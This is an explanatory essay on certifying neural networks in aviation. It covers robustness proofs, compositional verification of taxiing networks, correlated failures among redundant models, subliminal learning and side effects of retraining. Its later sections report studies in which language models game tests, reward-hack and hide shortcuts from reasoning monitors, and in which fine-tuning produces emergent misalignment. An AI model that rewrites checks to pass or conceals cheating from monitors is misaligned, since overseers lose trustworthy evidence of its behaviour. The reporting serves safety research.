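The maintenance networks have real contracts. An engineer knows what the inputs mean and which way the prediction should move when a part wears out. The image networks mostly have a substitute called local robustness. For a given image *x* and a small limit *ε*, the tool must show that

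if |*x*′<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*, then *x*′ gets the same label as *x*

This property is useful because networks sometimes change their answer after alterations that nobody would notice, but it is far from a complete contract. A network that labelled every image "no runway" would be perfectly robust. The property also covers only slightly altered versions of images already collected, so it does not apply to the same runway in rain.

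One group of networks in the competition was trained to make even this modest guarantee easier to prove, and these networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90 per cent of the pictures in a standard set of small images. One of the specially trained networks labelled 84 per cent correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 66 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another labelled 57 per cent correctly, and a tool could prove robustness to changes of up to 8 steps for 35 per cent.

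Certifiers would also have to trust the tools. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every claim that a property holds. Certifiers could then check the proof with a small separate program instead of having to trust the much larger tool that found it.

### Nobody can define a runway in pixels

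Suppose a landing network receives greyscale images of 360 by 200 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness. There are 256⁷²⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with more than 173,000 digits. Katz and colleagues wrote inequalities to describe an approaching aircraft, but nobody can write inequalities that pick out the images showing a runway. If engineers had those inequalities, they could program them directly and would not need a network.

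Learned components have labelled examples instead of written requirements. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a basic conflict with accepted aviation practice, because the requirements are implicit in the data when people should have written them down. A label gives the right answer for one image, but not which features of the image justify that answer or how far the image could change before the answer should change too.

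One way round this is to train a second network to generate images. In one of the competition's problems, a generator takes an aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces a picture of the taxiway for the network that steers the aircraft. The tools treat the two networks as one with only four inputs, two of which, position and heading, have clear physical meanings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems of this kind.

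The proof then covers every image the generator can produce. It does not cover wet tarmac or a dirty lens if the generator never learned to produce images of them. The engineers have replaced an impossible specification with a manageable one, but they now need evidence that the generator, a learned model of the camera, is accurate.

### Verifying everything except the network

Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues at NASA, Boeing and several universities apply assume-guarantee reasoning to an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow a taxiway's centreline. The controller and the aircraft's movements are simple enough to verify, so the researchers work out the weakest assumption about the network's output that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. Their proof does not include the image the network receives.

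A small invented example shows how this works. An aircraft on a taxiway is always on the left, in the centre or on the right. At each step, the network reports a position. The controller moves the aircraft one place to the right if the report is "left", one place to the left if it is "right", and straight ahead if it is "centre". There is no wind. The percentages in the table show how often the network gave each report in tests:

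| True position | Report: "left" | Report: "centre" | Report: "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 96%: returns to centre | 3.8%: stays on the left | 0.2%: leaves the taxiway |
| Centre | 2%: moves to the right | 96%: stays in the centre | 2%: moves to the left |
| Right | 0.2%: leaves the taxiway | 3.8%: stays on the right | 96%: returns to centre |

Only two of the six possible errors are dangerous, so the weakest assumption that guarantees safety is that the network never mistakes one side for the other. A network with 80 per cent accuracy would be safe if it never made this mistake, while the network in the table is unsafe despite being right 96 per cent of the time.

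The engineers can now estimate the risk. The aircraft spends about 4 per cent of its time on one side or the other, because 4 per cent of the reports at the centre send it there and the next report usually brings it back. The chance of leaving the taxiway is about 0.04 × 0.002 = 0.00008 per step. If the errors are independent, the chance over a journey of 300 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.00008)³⁰⁰ ≈ 2.4 per cent

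They can also monitor the assumption during operation. The monitor can count reports, even though it has no access to the true position. Every "left" report moves the aircraft one place to the right, so an aircraft that starts in the centre will leave the taxiway once it has acted on two more "left" reports than "right" ones, or the reverse. The monitor can stop it just before that happens. With wind, the count would no longer match the position, and the monitor might stop the aircraft needlessly or too late.

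Păsăreanu's group used these methods on TaxiNet, the 24-layer Boeing network that Fremont and colleagues had tested in simulation. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to derive the weakest assumption automatically. The analysis is pessimistic because it allows the network to report any position at any time, but for the same reason the result holds for any network with the same outputs. Engineers could retrain the network without repeating the proof, though they would have to measure again how often the assumption holds.

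In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates like the one above, measured on a representative set of images. They then calculated the probability that the whole system would fail. They also added run-time guards, based on analyses of the network itself, to make the system safer.

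The result depends on what the images represent. In the invented example, half the test images might be bright and half dark, and the network might confuse left and right in 0.02 per cent of the bright images and 0.38 per cent of the dark ones. The average error rate would still be 0.2 per cent, but the risk on a 300-step journey would be about 0.2 per cent in bright conditions and 4.5 per cent in the dark. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error rates for bright and dark images of the taxiway, and analyses what happens when the light changes on the way.

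With compositional verification, engineers can therefore prove a contract for the controller and identify exactly which of the network's errors matter. The network's side of the contract is still a statistic that applies only to conditions the test images cover. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still calls for better ways to manage the uncertainties in learned models.

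### Why test coverage reveals little

Test coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests exercise, is useful for conventional software because each branch corresponds to a choice that a programmer made. A network's code has almost no branches, so researchers have suggested counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered once a test has switched it on. Suppose a braking network has a single neuron, which computes

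*h* = max(0, 30 − *z*)

where *z* is the distance to an obstacle in metres. The car brakes whenever *h* is positive, but it is supposed to brake for any obstacle closer than 50 metres. A test at 20 metres gives *h* = 10, and the car brakes correctly. Coverage is now 100 per cent, yet the car will ignore an obstacle at 40 metres.

Tests on either side of 50 metres would reveal the fault, and a good tester would choose those distances because 50 is the figure in the requirement. An image network has no written requirement that a tester could use to locate the boundaries.

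Larger networks have the same problem. A single test can switch on every neuron if all the weighted sums are positive, but it covers only one of the possible patterns of on and off. An ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Many of these can never occur, but far too many remain to test one by one. Reluplex covers them by analysing large groups of patterns at once, which is possible only when there is a property to prove. Schweiger and colleagues report that testing alone cannot feasibly give a complex learned component the level of confidence that DO-178C requires.

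### Current reliability and the aviation target

Without a proof, the network's side of the contract depends on how reliably it performs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this for 18 general-purpose AI models with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models did very well by the usual measures:

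| How Google's researchers counted success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries within a group of variants | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Each of the five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they have the ability to answer these questions. But a contract must hold on every use, so the last row is the one that matters. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

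These error rates are far above the aviation target. A component that gave one answer per second and got 3 per cent wrong would make 108 errors an hour. A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours allows one error in 3.6 trillion answers. Even the limit for minor failures, one in 1,000 hours, allows only one error in 3.6 million answers.

The comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers kept only questions based on ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in earlier trials, so the models would do better on a random selection of easy questions. One wrong answer rarely causes an accident, and a system can combine several answers. A runway network also has a much narrower task than a general-purpose model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a benchmark score measures something different from reliability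 in service. To claim reliability, engineers have to specify the users, the conditions, what counts as a failure, and whether they are counting tasks, conversations or hours.

But even after generous allowances, the gap is many orders of magnitude. Averaging won't close it, because the same unusual image can cause an error every time. An aircraft maker that relied on such a component for a critical function would need a proof or a guard.

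### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers expect proofs to become available for far more than small networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already leading Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder.

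A specification can avoid the problem of defining a runway in pixels by describing the world instead. "The aircraft stays on the runway" is a statement about the world, like Bak and Tran's limit of 500 feet between aircraft. No one has to understand the network's weights either, because an AI system could propose a flight path, or write a conventional controller, and supply a proof that it is safe. Checking the proof is routine, even though finding it might be very hard.

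This expectation looks more realistic now than it did in 2024. Kelly and colleagues, in the same paper that documents failures on easy questions, mention AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. AI has also changed how networks are verified. Two researchers had the AI model Claude write the code for Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong verdicts.

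Faster proofs also help engineers improve their specifications. When 35 ACAS Xu networks violated one property, Katz and colleagues learned that the property was too strict. If each check takes seconds instead of hours, engineers can try many versions of a requirement and study the counterexamples. AI systems can suggest requirements too. But people still have to decide whether each counterexample shows a fault in the network or in the requirement, and a proof does not cover a hazard that nobody thought to include. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have saved the spacecraft.

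For perception, the part that lacks a specification is now the model of the environment. If an aircraft finds the runway with a camera, a proof that it stays on the runway requires a description of how the runway, the weather and the lens produce an image. Engineers can write equations for how an aircraft turns, but they have none that cover every kind of glare, snow and worn paint. A learned image generator can be used instead, but it then needs a contract of its own.

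Easier proof is therefore most immediately useful for the conventional parts of the system. Engineers can already write a specification for a guard, a backup controller or an operating system kernel, and the work involved in proof has been a main reason for not verifying more of them. A landing system could come with a proof that it is safe whenever the network's position error stays below a certain limit. Its makers would still have to find out from test images and flights how often the error exceeds that limit.

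## Do learned components fail independently?

If a landing network misplaces the runway in one image out of 1,000, a designer might add a second network with the same error rate and accept a position only when the two agree. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in one image out of a million. Partitioning stops a fault in one network from damaging the other through shared memory, processor time or devices. But networks in separate partitions can still fail together from a common cause, such as glare in an image that both receive or the same gap in their training data.

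### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had to ask whether components fail independently long before they used learned ones. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs this way to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. The method relies on the programs not making the same mistake.

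*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

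Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times. If these failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. But version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed, even though the two programmers were at different universities. Many other pairs never failed together, so the reliability of a two-program system would have depended heavily on which two programs its designers picked.

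Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

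The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing the work. The researchers accepted that extra versions may help, but warned that the gain may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently.

### What a small correlation costs

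Suppose two components each fail on a random input with probability *p*. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the components always fail together. The first term is the result under independence, and the second is the extra risk from correlation. For *p* = 1 in 1,000:

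| Correlation *r* | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the components failed independently. It also reduces the benefit of making each component more reliable. If each component fails a tenth as often, joint failures become 100 times rarer when *r* is 0, but only about ten times rarer when *r* stays at 0.1.

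Failures can be correlated even when the components have no connection to each other. Suppose 1 per cent of images contain strong glare, and each of two networks misreads a tenth of those images but no others. Each network then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all images. If the networks err independently on glare images, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all images. The correlation between their failures is then about 0.1, entirely because some images are harder than others.

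Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can remove this effect by collecting more hard cases, because new ones keep appearing. They ask whether any test set for a self-driving car would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi.

Testing cannot establish a very low correlation either. To show that *r* is below 0.001 in the example above, engineers would have to distinguish one joint failure in a million inputs from two. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. The Littlewood-Rushby bound avoids the problem only when one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults, which is not credible for a large network.

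### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with the idea again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers who share training, a programming language or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models may be even more alike, because their developers train them on similar text.

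Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
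| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The figures do not give *r*, because they leave out how often both models are wrong, but they are relevant to a monitor that compares two outputs. Such a monitor can reject outputs that differ, but it accepts an error when both are wrong in the same way. At the HELM rate, it would miss 60 per cent of joint errors. The rate might be lower for a runway position, which can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

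More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and other similarities. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised this agreement by about 5.5 percentage points, while having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

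*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if they were independent. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions if they were independent. If they actually match on 91 per cent, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, *k* is the same as *r* in the formula for joint failure, so these two would both be wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, compared with the 1 per cent expected under independence.

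Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also accounts for how much probability each model assigns to each wrong answer. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not explain much of the trend, and preliminary results suggested that a different network architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

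Correlated errors are also a problem for guards that use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

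Both studies used models that developers have since replaced with more accurate ones. If the trend has continued, the best current models make even more similar mistakes. Neither study tested networks for runways or roads. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception networks are more reliable than their individual members, but they see no sound way to estimate how much reliability a second network adds to a particular system.

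### Common ancestry as a hidden connection

Some shared errors have an obvious source. In Kim and colleagues' study, two Meta models, one built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them, so a buyer who chose these two for diversity would have gained almost no diversity.

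Models can also influence each other through data that appear harmless. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
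2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. The figure fell to 13 per cent when the researchers left out a standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training.

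Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share. For example, a single weight, initially 1.0, might affect both the numbers a model writes and its preference for wolves. If making the teacher prefer wolves raises this weight to 1.2, the teacher's numbers also change slightly. A student that starts at 1.0 can match those numbers by raising the same weight to 1.2, and it then prefers wolves too. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers and the preference might depend on separate weights, so learning the numbers would not change the preference.

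The effect also occurs outside language models. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A second network with the same starting weights receives only random noise and learns to copy three spare outputs of the first network that are unrelated to digits. It still learns to recognise digits, which the paper attributes to a coordinate system the two networks share from the start.

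Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is and how much it depends on common ancestry. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it after full retraining, and also between models with different starting weights. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference:

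| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

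In these number tests, common ancestry made the effect much stronger but was not necessary for it. Common ancestry gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that a student from a different base model acquired traits just as readily, and attributes this to models trained on similar data representing words in similar ways.

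Aircraft makers could accidentally connect two networks that are meant to fail independently. Two suppliers might start from the same public image network, or one might use the other's network to label its training images. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often have another AI system label their training sets because the sets are so large. If the same system labels both suppliers' images, both networks can learn its mistakes. Through subliminal learning, a network might also pass on a trait that no reviewer could find in the labels.

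The traits in these experiments were mostly preferences for animals, so the experiments do not show that a runway network would pass on a blind spot this way. But reviewers can't rule out a connection by inspecting the data alone. They also need to know where each network's weights came from and which other models helped train it.

### Two dissimilar networks for level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues use dissimilarity to raise the design assurance level of a system that finds airport signs in camera images. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel described an earlier version in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. It had one network and only informed the pilot, so level D was enough. If the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without permission, the new version can warn the crew or brake the aircraft, which requires level C.

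The researchers used two level D networks and a conventional monitor that compares them. If the networks report different types of sign, or place the sign too far apart, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The team varied several things:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
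| Core network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Programming tools | MATLAB | Python |
| Developers | One person or group | Different people |

The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, although the team tested only the models and did not install them on aircraft computers.

Both networks still receive images from one camera through the same processing software, so a dirty lens or a fault in that software affects both. They also have the same data requirements, which list three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. If the list omits a condition that matters, both training sets may omit it. Both sets also come from simulators, which may leave out the same details of real signs.

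The monitor compares the two networks' boxes around a sign by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. It accepts any result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by half their width and still pass, because the result is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to achieve a particular rate of undetected errors.

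Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 level C objectives. They met 14 directly and four by testing the models, and justified the other five by the two-network architecture. These five include tracing requirements and measuring test coverage, the obstacles that Dmitriev's earlier work had identified at level C. The case for level C therefore relies on the two networks failing independently for the objectives that lack other evidence.

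There is little evidence that the two networks fail independently. The second network achieved an average precision of 100 per cent on its test images, and the team measured how closely the two networks' boxes matched. But the paper does not report how often both networks made the same error. It argues that the networks should make different mistakes because their designs, data and developers differ. Supporters of N-version programming argued the same way before Knight and Leveson's experiment.

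At this level of reliability, the researchers could have measured the correlation between the networks' errors. Suppose each network gets 5 per cent of signs wrong. On 10,000 labelled images, independent networks would both be wrong about 25 times, while a correlation of 0.1 would produce about 73 joint errors, a difference that is easy to detect. The earlier version's synthetic test set had only about 150 images, which would produce roughly one joint error or none in either case.

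### Earning independence

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. For learned components, using different sensors is usually the best first step. A second camera network receives the same glare as the first, but radar or satellite navigation does not. In the earlier example, replacing one camera network with a sensor whose errors were unrelated to glare would reduce joint failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, if the two had no other common cause of failure. Designers would still have to consider causes such as a shared power supply, or heavy rain that degrades both a camera and a radar.

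Where both components need cameras, developers can make the two training datasets differ more than Dmitriev and colleagues did. One team might use real images from one set of airports, and the other images from different airports, labeled by different people. The networks should start from unrelated weights, and neither should train on the other's output. Each team should also write its own list of the conditions the data must cover, so that one team's omission does not leave a gap in both datasets.

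Using different methods may help more than using different networks. The conventional vision and inertial monitors in the taxiing trial used no training data, so they could not share a gap in the network's. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a perception system that predicts what its sensors should detect next from its current model of the surroundings. If a car that the system has been tracking suddenly disappears, the failed prediction is a warning. The system might infer that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, is hiding the car. A second network that looked only at the current image could easily miss the truck too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this predictive design could justify modest confidence, but no more.

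Engineers can also test the pair as one component, without assuming independence. By the same calculation as for the landing network's test approaches, 30,000 representative inputs without a joint error would support a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million would take three million inputs, each with a known correct answer.

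## Can the effects of training be kept inside one part?

A test result applies to the network the engineers tested. If developers later retrain that network to recognise snow-covered runways, the premise of local change requires that the evidence for the system's other functions stay valid. This is easiest when those functions run on separate networks, because retraining one network does not change the others' weights. But functions often share a network, which saves computing time and lets them use the same image features.

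### How one update reaches another function

Suppose a network much smaller than Boeing's TaxiNet also estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. It reduces each image to a single number *x*, multiplies that by a shared weight *w* to get *h* = *wx*, and then calculates

distance = *a* · *h*  and  heading = *b* · *h*

For one image, *x* is 2, and the weights are *w* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The network therefore reports a distance of 2 metres and a heading of 4 degrees. The heading is right, but the true distance is 3 metres. The developers train the network on this image to correct the distance, using the loss *L* = ½(distance − 3)². The gradients are

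∂*L*/∂*a* = (2 − 3) · *h* = −2

∂*L*/∂*w* = (2 − 3) · *a* · *x* = −2

Both weights contributed to the error, so the training program changes both. With a step size of 0.1, each rises from 1 to 1.2:

| | Before the update | After the update | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight *w* | 1 | 1.2 | |
| Distance weight *a* | 1 | 1.2 | |
| Heading weight *b* | 2 | 2 | |
| Distance | 2 m | 2.88 m | 3 m |
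| Heading | 4° | 4.8° | 4° |

The distance has improved, but the heading is now wrong by 0.8 degrees, although its own weight has not changed and the loss did not mention it. The size of the shift follows from the two functions' dependence on *w*:

change in heading = −*η* · ∂*L*/∂*w* · ∂(heading)/∂*w* = −0.1 × (−2) × 4 = 0.8

In a real network, every shared weight adds a term like this. The terms may cancel out for one image, but nothing makes them cancel out for all images.

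A kernel cannot prevent this interference by restricting access to memory, because both functions need *w* to produce their outputs. The kernel could give each function its own copy of *w*, but then the aircraft would have two networks. Also, the harmful change usually happens on a training computer, long before anyone loads the weights into an aircraft.

Developers can protect the heading by freezing *w* and training only *a*. After a few more steps, *a* reaches 1.5, the distance is 3 metres, and the heading is still exactly 4 degrees. This works because *h* already contains the information needed to calculate the distance. If snow hid the features that *h* depends on, no value of *a* would give reliable distances, and the developers would have to change the shared layer.

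They could also include heading examples in the retraining, which would push the heading back towards 4 degrees. This is sensible practice, but the earlier test results still would not apply, because the heading would now depend on new weights that those tests did not measure.

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems have known this problem since the 2010s as the CACE principle, short for "changing anything changes everything". It applies to inputs as well as functions. If the distribution of one input changes, or developers add or remove an input, retraining may change the weights on all the others. Changing a training setting, such as the step size, can have the same effect.

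### Narrow training, broad change

Such side effects can spread widely in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several of them, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

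The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect.

Later work points to features inside the models that act like the shared weight in the taxiing example. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into features. One feature, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", steered the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a different character.

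*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned examples strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adjusting a single feature could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

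On this account, strengthening a feature for a villainous character makes insecure code more likely, which reduces the loss on the training examples. The same feature influences answers about other subjects, so those answers change too. When the user asks for insecure code as a lesson, a helpful assistant would write it anyway, so strengthening the feature does less to reduce the loss.

A team that fine-tuned a model to write code and then tested only its code would have missed the broader change. Nobody has shown that a runway network has anything like a persona, but its developers have the same problem because they do not know beforehand which functions depend on the features that retraining will alter.

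### Training on a monitor's verdicts

Retraining can also spoil the evidence that engineers use to supervise a model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, penalizing these signs can make them less frequent while the model takes shortcuts as often as before.

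Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The analysis covers a small training run that did not contribute to any production model:

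| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. If hacks increased by 26 per cent, as their signs did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

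Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced the same kind of failure deliberately. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a given value, and return a short program that tested the answer. It could cheat in three ways:

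- It could replace the test with one that always passes.
- It could delete the check that each number appears only once.
- It could substitute an easier puzzle.

The researchers' monitor detected only the first kind of cheating, replacing the test. Without a countermeasure, the model learned to do this in most of its attempts. When the researchers deducted reward for every attempt the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26 per cent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

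A model can avoid a penalty for detected cheating either by behaving well or by cheating in a way that the monitor misses. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average, a detected cheat earns 0 after the penalty, and an undetected cheat earns 1. Training then strengthens the undetected cheat, because it strengthens whatever earns the most.

The same would apply to a guard on an aircraft. If developers trained a taxiing network to avoid the guard's interventions, a low rate of interventions would no longer be good evidence of safe steering. The network might have learned to make errors that the guard's position estimates do not reveal. Training many versions and choosing the one with the fewest interventions causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Developers therefore need at least one check whose results they never use for training or selection.

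### Confining updates to chosen weights

Freezing a layer protects its weights from all training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a more selective method, in which the type of example determines which weights it may change. In simplified form, the rule for each weight is

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m*(*x*) · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *m*(*x*) is 1 if example *x* may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Setting *m* to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. In the taxiing example, developers could set *m* to 0 for *w* on distance examples and 1 on heading examples. Correcting the distance would then leave the heading at 4 degrees, but later heading examples could still improve the shared layer. The mask affects only the updates, and every weight still helps to calculate the outputs.

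In most experiments with gradient routing, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They train the model to keep a subject such as virology in certain neurons, then delete those neurons and test what knowledge remains. This is also a good test of confinement, because any virology the model learned in other neurons survives the deletion.

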